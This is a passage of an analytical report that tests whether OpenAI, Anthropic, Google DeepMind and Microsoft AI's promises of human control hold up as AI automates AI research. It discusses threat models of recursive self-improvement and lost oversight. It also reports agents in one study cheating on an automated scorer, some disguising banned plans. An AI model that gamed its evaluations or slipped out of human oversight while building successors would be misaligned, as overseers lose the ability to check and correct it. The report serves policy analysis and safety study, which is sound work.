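# Automating AI research as a test of AI companies' pro-human claims: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI

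## What automated AI research is and what the four companies promise about human control

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of making AI systems. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development (R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. This wide definition covers everything from a programmer letting a chatbot finish a line of code to a laboratory with no people in it.

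Four companies have taken public positions on how far automated AI research should go: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Microsoft AI, the division of Microsoft that Mustafa Suleyman runs. All four say they will keep people in charge of the AI they build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report that AI already does part of the work of building their next models. Microsoft AI rejects open-ended self-improvement but is working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance.

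The two aims are in tension because a person who hands research to an AI system may no longer closely follow how it is done. Some of the companies are open about this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI published its account of AI-assisted research on the same September weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of self-improving AI while working to build it. According to CSET, some observers expect AI research to become fully automated, with faster progress and less human control over it, while others regard AI in the laboratory as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

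### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its abilities come mostly from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of data. Later they add reinforcement-learning (RL) training, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A full-scale run uses a lot of computing power, or "compute", so researchers first test their ideas in smaller experiments.

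*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It is modeled on O\*NET, a standard American database that describes about 1,000 jobs by the tasks people do in them. OpenAI used the same six phases to sort the work of its own AI agents in *Research acceleration* (2026).

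An invented example shows how the phases fit together. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if RL training gave it credit for partial solutions. Somebody first has to decide whether the idea is worth the staff time and compute. The researcher then designs the experiment and writes an engineering specification, and the team builds the code and datasets, including the tests that will measure success. A small model trains under the new scheme while engineers watch for crashes and keep the hardware working. The team then analyzes the results, since a higher score may reflect a real improvement, a bug or luck. Finally, the researcher communicates the findings to colleagues, and the decision-makers may drop the idea, ask for a larger test, or put the change into a core training run, the large run that produces one of the company's main models.

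Epoch AI was careful to separate out tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because researchers disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. OpenAI's data point to a similar divide. In January 2026 its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, worked mainly on research and infrastructure code. By August researchers were using them more in every phase, and especially for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This fraction measures only the amount of text. A decision may take one sentence and the code that carries it out ten thousand lines, so a small share of the text does not by itself show that agents have little influence on decisions.

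The phases also explain why a large gain in one kind of work need not bring an equal gain overall. OpenAI says that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that a process can go only as fast as the parts that have not sped up allow. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude began to produce much more of it.

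### Degrees of automation

How far AI research has been automated is better judged by what people still supply than by how much work AI does. At the lowest level of automation, people supply both the goal and the method, and AI saves them some typing. At a higher level they supply only the goal, and at the highest they supply neither.

The mildest form of automated AI research is using AI as a coding tool. Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff asked chatbots for snippets of code and copied them into their text editors. The staff decided what code to write, where it should go and whether it worked.

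When AI does assigned tasks, a person names the problem and the system works out how to solve it. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours; Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

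A larger step is to let AI run a whole project under supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of it in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could score their attempts against a fixed target, which is easier than first having to work out what would count as success. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

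People still largely choose the research questions. Anthropic's example is a senior employee asking what the team should build next quarter. The closest available measurement of AI's ability to make such choices covers much smaller ones. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to the human's choice in 51% of cases, and that of Claude Mythos Preview in 64% in April 2026. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The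 test therefore provides evidence that models are getting better at steering an investigation, but little evidence about their ability to decide which investigations are worth doing.

Nobody has yet shown an AI system building its successor without people. Anthropic dates this stage "20XX?" and describes it as agents building and training models themselves, so that future versions of Claude could continuously improve Claude.

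These degrees describe the division of labour broadly, and one laboratory can be at several of them at once. Epoch AI therefore rates each task separately on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks of the task under close human direction; at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request; and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A company might reach 4 in monitoring training runs but stay at 1 in allocating compute. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss.

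### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. "Full" RSI needs no human involvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made it a central concern of AI risk research in the 2000s and 2010s.

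Companies and journalists now use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for much less than its strict sense. Anthropic stays close to that sense, describing a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) likewise treats self-improvement as a goal developers are still pursuing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) instead uses RSI to mean that AI helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. An agent that does assigned tasks already fits that description. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in present systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI has an RSI Lab that uses AI to help redesign the AI development process. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be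 OpenAI's "new AGI", a comparison with artificial general intelligence, the older and equally loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Used loosely, the term covers everything from AI that carries out assigned tasks to a laboratory without people. It usually excludes AI used only as a coding tool, though the boundary is not sharp. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers have stressed the difference between agents that respond to human engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort. A company can therefore claim progress towards RSI and deny that it has RSI without contradicting itself.

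80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that the loop could speed itself up. If AI takes over a large share of coding and experiments, a more powerful model arrives sooner and does still more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe before it helps build the next. Whether progress would keep accelerating this way is uncertain. Google DeepMind researchers and university colleagues studied the question in *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2026 paper. According to Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026), they found no historical precedent that would allow a forecast. They concluded that capabilities might surge or stagnate, and that friction in natural systems tends to slow growth before it becomes explosive.

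Much also depends on whether safety work speeds up along with the rest of AI research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also research safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but writes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Anthropic says automation could speed up safety work, but that the rare misbehaviour of present models could also compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

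### What the companies promise

A pro-human claim is a company's public statement that its AI will serve people and stay under their control. Making this claim sets the company apart from some thinkers who believe that AI, as a more capable kind of mind, may rightly succeed humanity, and that people should eventually hand over the future to it.

Suleyman does so most directly. In a post on X, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he wrote that developers have no right to bring "a new species of conscious beings" into the world. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he makes Microsoft AI's own pro-human claim, that humans matter more than AI and that the company will build a subordinate, controllable AI that keeps humanity "in the driving seat". Its position on automated research is to refuse it. Suleyman put this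 most sharply in an essay republished by interest.co.nz, where he wrote that the project of "humanist superintelligence" is to avoid at all costs an unbounded entity with total autonomy.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also says that any advance towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) must depend on the ability to preserve human control, and that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

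Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is its 2025 safety plan. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*, the plan calls for AI systems that recognise their own uncertainty, block questionable actions and escalate decisions when appropriate. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *l'AGI è sicura secondo DeepMind*, the plan treats self-improving AI research as plausible and potentially dangerous. *What comes after AGI?*, by the company's research scientist Genewein (2026), presents such research as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. If the blogger The Random Archivist quotes him correctly in *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin went further in October 2026, saying that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models.

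Anthropic's claim is largely a warning. It writes that full RSI might raise the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up. Meanwhile, it is delegating a growing share of AI development to Claude. Anthropic does not consider full RSI inevitable, but writes that it could arrive before most institutions are ready.

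Companies also make more specific commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of AI capability to required safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has defined one level as AI that doubles the pace of the company's research. Before reaching that level, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and have monitoring in place for all of its internal AI development, according to 80,000 Hours.

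## How to tell a limit from timing or branding

Automating AI research does not by itself break a company's promise to keep people in charge. Some campaigners come close to treating it as a breach. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, September 2026) makes the demand in its title on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Others see nothing wrong with using AI to improve AI. We should ask whether the test is fair before holding the four companies to it.

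### Why automation might count against the claim

Chan, Winter and colleagues set out the case in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

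They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Automated research could cause this by adding to the research workforce. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost as much to run as today's AI, one such company's computers could do the work of at least several million researchers.

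The danger most relevant to a pro-human claim is that people lose control over what the next system is like. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the skill to recognise them. A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successor. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the faults of the agents that built it and is better able to act on them. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. They also point out that once agents choose research goals as well as methods, people may no longer know what the research is for.

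Institutions would also have less time to respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. If laboratory progress speeds up and the rest of society does not, such threats would advance faster than the defences against them.

Finally, automated AI research could concentrate power in whoever owns it. A company or state could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive one, and that prospect might tempt rivals to strike first. This danger would remain even if the AI obeyed its owner perfectly. A company that keeps control of its AI can still leave everyone else with less say, which is hard to reconcile with a promise made to humanity.

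How serious these dangers are depends partly on whether progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues use a simple growth model in which A is the quality of AI software. Extra research effort raises A, and an exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. A second exponent, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

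Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

These estimates are uncertain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r extends well below 1. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. The calculation also assumes that compute and data never run short. Training runs can take three months or more, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth cannot become infinitely fast unless the time for each cycle of the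 loop rapidly approaches zero. An intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as the expected result.

However, people could lose control of the next AI system without an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this risk exists at today's pace of development, because companies already give AI agents work that few people check.

### What automated safety research can do

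Companies can reply that automated researchers will work on safety too. OpenAI makes this argument, and Anthropic has tested part of it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme that covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

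For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small, openly available model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Agents could see one another's results before trying again, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden to check whether a fix worked beyond the tests the agents had tuned it on.

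For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved on the untrained model, including on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. For comparison, 28 researchers, each with at least a year's work in technical AI safety, had up to eight hours to devise their own methods. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

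The comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without a chance to see its score and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, against 20% for the human proposals, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

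The check on general abilities was also coarse, reliably catching only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated only re-ran the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, though some tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the cheating produced a reported result.

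The study shows that AI can do useful safety research once somebody has identified a fault and built a test for it. It gives much less reason to think that safety will keep pace with capability. Chen and colleagues worry that it may not, because harder failures might appear only during days of work by an agent, while improvements in capability are easier to measure. Agents also cannot train away a fault that nobody has noticed. For example, when Anthropic examined security incidents involving its own models, it found that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. The same loop of proposing, training and scoring would also work with a capability benchmark. A company can therefore cite the study to justify automating some safety work, but it needs another reason to automate the rest.

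### Keeping the decisions, or keeping the lead

Another reply is that people can hand over the work and keep the decisions that matter. This is broadly true so far. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that using AI to improve AI is longstanding and that fear of it could lead to bans on valuable progress. He sees danger in a narrower case, where AI controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against that. He wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact".

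That phrase is also the weak point in the reply. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Agents also help to build the tests for new models and summarise the results. An executive deciding on a release may therefore be relying on evidence that AI selected. The pressure to drop the remaining human steps grows as the other steps get faster. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

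Companies can also say that if they hold back, someone less careful will take the lead. If an early advantage in automated research compounds, a company that holds back could lose its influence over how the technology develops. Delay would also postpone benefits such as medical cures. Competition is a good argument for rules that bind every company, and according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI called in November 2026 for common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. The argument is a weaker defence of any one company's conduct, because any company with a competitor can use it against any rule.

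It is therefore fair to ask what a company has ruled out, but not to fail it merely because AI does some of its research. All these replies depend on people still being able to stop the process if safety work lags, their decisions become a formality or the leader turns out to be careless. A company that intends to keep this ability can say when it would use it.

### The six questions

The following questions apply to any public position on automated AI research.

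1. What act or system does the rule exclude, in terms an outsider could check? "Recursive self-improvement" is too loose a term to do this by itself. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, takes up the problem of telling routine AI development from the real thing. A company can partly avoid it by naming an act, such as starting a large training run without a named person's approval. If it names neither an act nor a measurable level of ability, nobody can tell when it has broken the rule.

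2. What condition starts or lifts the rule? A ban that lasts until outsiders accept the safeguards is very different from one that lasts until March. It also matters who decides that the condition has arrived. A company that measures its own models can put off the start of a rule by choosing a lenient test, or end it by declaring its safeguards adequate.

3. Does the rule cover research or only release, and does it bind the whole company or one unit? Developers use their newest models internally first, and that is where the models help to build their successors. A ban on selling a model leaves this work untouched. A promise by one division, likewise, may not bind its parent company or the suppliers whose models it uses.

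4. Who decides, and who outside the company can see? METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had commissioned the study and given METR extensive access. But as Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence on the ground that it might help competitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much compute went to safety dropped out of the study midway. METR could see a good deal, and the public had to take much of it on trust.

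5. Is the company near enough to the line for the rule to cost it anything? Giving up something you cannot do is free. Anthropic told investors before its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*. Whatever its rules require at that point is about to have a price. A company much further from its line may be just as sincere, but it has not yet had to choose.

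6. Has the rule held when tested? The company wrote the rule and can usually rewrite it, so its conduct under pressure tells us more than the wording. The useful cases are those where keeping the rule would have cost it a launch, money or its lead. Agents can break rules as well as executives, and Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. If no such occasion has arisen, the answer is "not yet", which counts neither for the company nor against it.

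### From the answers to a verdict

Limits, timing and branding differ mainly in what they exclude and what would lift the exclusion. A limit excludes something the company could otherwise do, regardless of the date or what its rivals are doing. A conditional limit excludes it until the company meets a stated condition, such as proof of adequate safeguards. With timing, the company accepts the same end point but wants to reach it later, more slowly or together with its rivals. Branding excludes nothing that the company would otherwise do. The invented statements below show the difference.

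| Invented statement | What it excludes | What lifts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No AI system may authorise a large training run." | Runs that no person has authorised | Nothing | Limit |
| "Our best model will do no capability research until an outside auditor accepts our safeguards." | One use of the model | The auditor's acceptance | Conditional limit |
| "We will wait three months before using a new model in research." | The same use, for three months | The calendar | Timing |
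| "We will only ever build AI that honours humanity." | Nothing an outsider could identify | Nothing to lift | Branding |

The verdict's value depends on the remaining answers. A ban on releasing a model may be a good limit on release but not cover research. If a company alone judges whether it has met its own condition, and shows nobody the evidence, its conditional limit can become a matter of timing as soon as a rival pulls ahead. If the company has no prospect of reaching a limit, even a clearly worded one may be branding for now.

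Timing can still be useful. Business Standard reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to gain time for security and alignment work. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research into more capable successors. Both measures are timing because they end as time passes, but the 14-day wait also directly limits the use of AI to build better AI, since Anthropic goes without its best research tool during that period.

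OpenAI argued the same day for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each new threshold. This is a conditional limit in form, but it is a proposal about what society should do, so it does not yet rule anything out.

### "Explicit human approval": the Beijing red line

A statement from outside the four companies shows how much the wording of a limit matters. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of the resulting statement included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI may copy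 or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". The same condition applies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a developer cannot avoid the rule by giving the successor a new name.

It sounds strict, but in another part of Anthropic's August study one AI system improved a slightly more capable one, which is exactly what the Beijing statement is about. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

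Whether the experiment crossed the red line depends on what people had to approve, which the statement leaves unclear. Researchers chose the task, set the rules and supplied the scoring. If approving the project once is enough, they gave both approval and assistance. If every new round of training needs its own approval, somebody would have had to examine each of the 50-odd solutions before Sonnet 5 could try it.

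On the looser reading, nearly all current practice complies. Anthropic says that AI now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. By its definition, agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. A laboratory could go much further and still comply. Its agents could choose the questions, run the experiments, write the code for the next model and then bring one finished plan to an executive to sign. The "assistance" requirement might rule out a laboratory where people only signed, though a developer could argue that providing the computers counts as assistance.

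The statement also leaves open what the person approving has to understand. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a company could test for this by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among those that agents submit for approval, and counting how many the people in charge reject. American airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that security staff watch.

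The Beijing statement does well on some of the six questions and poorly on others. It names a prohibited act and covers research as well as release, but it does not define "improve", and anyone's approval could lift the ban. The scientists said developers should demonstrate that their systems will not cross the line, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later specified that they must demonstrate this to domestic authorities. In 2024 the rule would have restricted developers little, since only a year earlier the best systems could manage research tasks lasting no more than seconds. The rule has also never been tested as a company's own rule would be, because the scientists were proposing it to governments and it bound no developer.

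The red line is therefore formally a conditional limit, and a company could meet the condition by signing a piece of paper. In a 2026 paper with Chan, Hinton and Bengio add the missing detail. They suggest that governments require companies to report how they decide to widen the internal use of AI researchers and where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. With that information, an outsider could begin to judge how meaningful a human approval was.

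### Common misreadings

People often mistake a forecast for a goal. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers believed the "singularity" had arrived, meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Someone who believes this may welcome it, dread it or be trying to prevent it. Chan and colleagues likewise note that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki's name is on that paper, but that doesn't make the date an OpenAI plan or the constraints he supports OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal, because the company has said it is working towards it.

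A delayed release is also easy to mistake for a limit on research. Customers may wait months for a model while the developer's own agents use it every day to build the next one. The public then sees restraint, and the company may even increase its lead over anyone who has to work with older models. The length of a pause matters less than what the company paused. Holding back a training run or the use of a model in research slows the cycle of AI building better AI, but holding back only a product does not.

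Adjectives also cause confusion, though less obviously. Microsoft AI's refusal of "unbounded" self-improvement becomes a prohibition only when somebody says where the bound lies and who may move it, even though it already sounds like one. The same goes for "meaningful" oversight and "appropriate" safeguards. A reader can test such a word by trying to describe a project that the company wants to carry out but would have to cancel because of it.

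## OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal it announced in October 2025. It has kept the name and the date since then but has changed its account of how much the system will do without people. This matters because the company promises to keep people in control.

### How the wording developed

Before OpenAI set the target, its chief executive suggested in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that the most significant thing about advanced AI might be that people can use it to do AI research faster. Altman imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. He called the tools of the time a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he distinguished them from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously. He gave no date for an automated researcher, and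 he put solving alignment ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

In a livestream with Pachocki on 28 October 2025, Altman announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might "totally fail", but that the public had a right to know because the possible effects were so large. According to *OpenAI's Plan* (Harvey, 2025), Pachocki described the 2028 researcher as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The Decoder took this to mean a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects.

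Nine days later, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which said that the best existing systems seemed closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. OpenAI suggested that safety research could inform decisions such as whether "the whole field" should slow down as it approaches systems capable of RSI, but did not say whether it should. Its firmest statement was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This principle covers deployment but does not address what a company may build and use in its own laboratory.

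Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" by March 2026. Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center". Even the intern was supposed to be "autonomous" at this point.

OpenAI's tone changed in June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would keep a long-term role in deciding what is worth doing. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated this as a retreat from full autonomy but left open whether the reasons were technical or social.

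On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it aims to build an automated AI researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance both alignment and deep learning, the method behind today's models. It reported "strong progress" towards meeting this goal by March 2028. Fortune (2026) still described the planned system as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

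### Whether the goal changed

Pachocki's "autonomously delivering" is compatible with OpenAI's later wording, "under human supervision." Pachocki was describing how much of a project the system could do by itself, while the September wording concerns how people oversee it. A system could complete a project without daily instructions even if people chose the goal and could stop the work.

The June wording is harder to reconcile with the original goal. "A significant fraction of our research" describes how OpenAI divides up its work and implies little about what any one system can do. OpenAI could reach that fraction with thousands of interns doing small tasks, without ever building a system able to take on a large project. It had arguably reached it by the end of the summer, when its agents were running for more hours than its researchers worked. If that had been the whole goal, little would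 have been left to do by 2028, yet in September OpenAI again described the automated AI researcher as something it had still to create. Altman and Pachocki had also presented their June sentence as an "internal belief" about what "may" happen, which reads more like a cautious forecast than a new target.

OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its description of the researcher but probably not its ambition. We can't be sure, because OpenAI defined the intern by the kind and length of tasks it can do, and none of these statements defines the researcher that way. In March 2028 OpenAI could declare success with a system that runs whole projects or with one that shares the work with staff.

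The September wording is also a weaker commitment to human supervision than it first appears. An automated researcher that "can" work under supervision may be equally able to work without it, and OpenAI does not rule out letting it do so.

### The claim to have an automated research intern

In the same September post, OpenAI said that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first of its two goals, an automated research intern that does well-defined tasks, some a few days long, under human direction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’ and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the result.

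That is true, but OpenAI had set part of the standard in advance. Heaven had reported in March that the intern was meant to handle tasks that take a person a few days. Between March and September, "under human direction" replaced the word "autonomous". This made the goal easier to meet, because an agent that needs help along the way can still qualify.

Over the six months before the post, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These are the longest tasks for which OpenAI described a result in the text, and they take a working day at most, while the definition refers to a few days. The definition also sets no success rate, so an agent that only sometimes completes such a task could meet it. Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, which would normally take days of work, makes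 OpenAI's claim plausible, but OpenAI's published figures do not show how often its agents complete tasks of that length.

The way OpenAI measured success adds some uncertainty. An AI classifier reviewed records of agents' work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. That is sensible for tasks like bug fixes, which either work or don't, but it is more of a problem for exploratory research, where unclear outcomes are common and interpreting them is an important part of a researcher's work.

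*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test of that kind of work, run by a Princeton-based team with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute. The team gave frontier agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When an AI reviewer pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something else.

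There are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result also doesn't contradict OpenAI's intern claim, which covers only well-defined tasks. It is more relevant to the 2028 goal, because a system delivering larger projects by itself would need to recognise when a line of research is failing and change course, which these agents did badly.

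### What OpenAI's figures measure

According to OpenAI's September figures, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the ratio means about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. A researcher could produce that by keeping four agents busy for a little over six hours. Before June 2026 the ratio had been below one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends on its own mistakes counts as much as time it spends solving the problem.

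OpenAI published newer figures in November. The table sets them beside the earlier ones.

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

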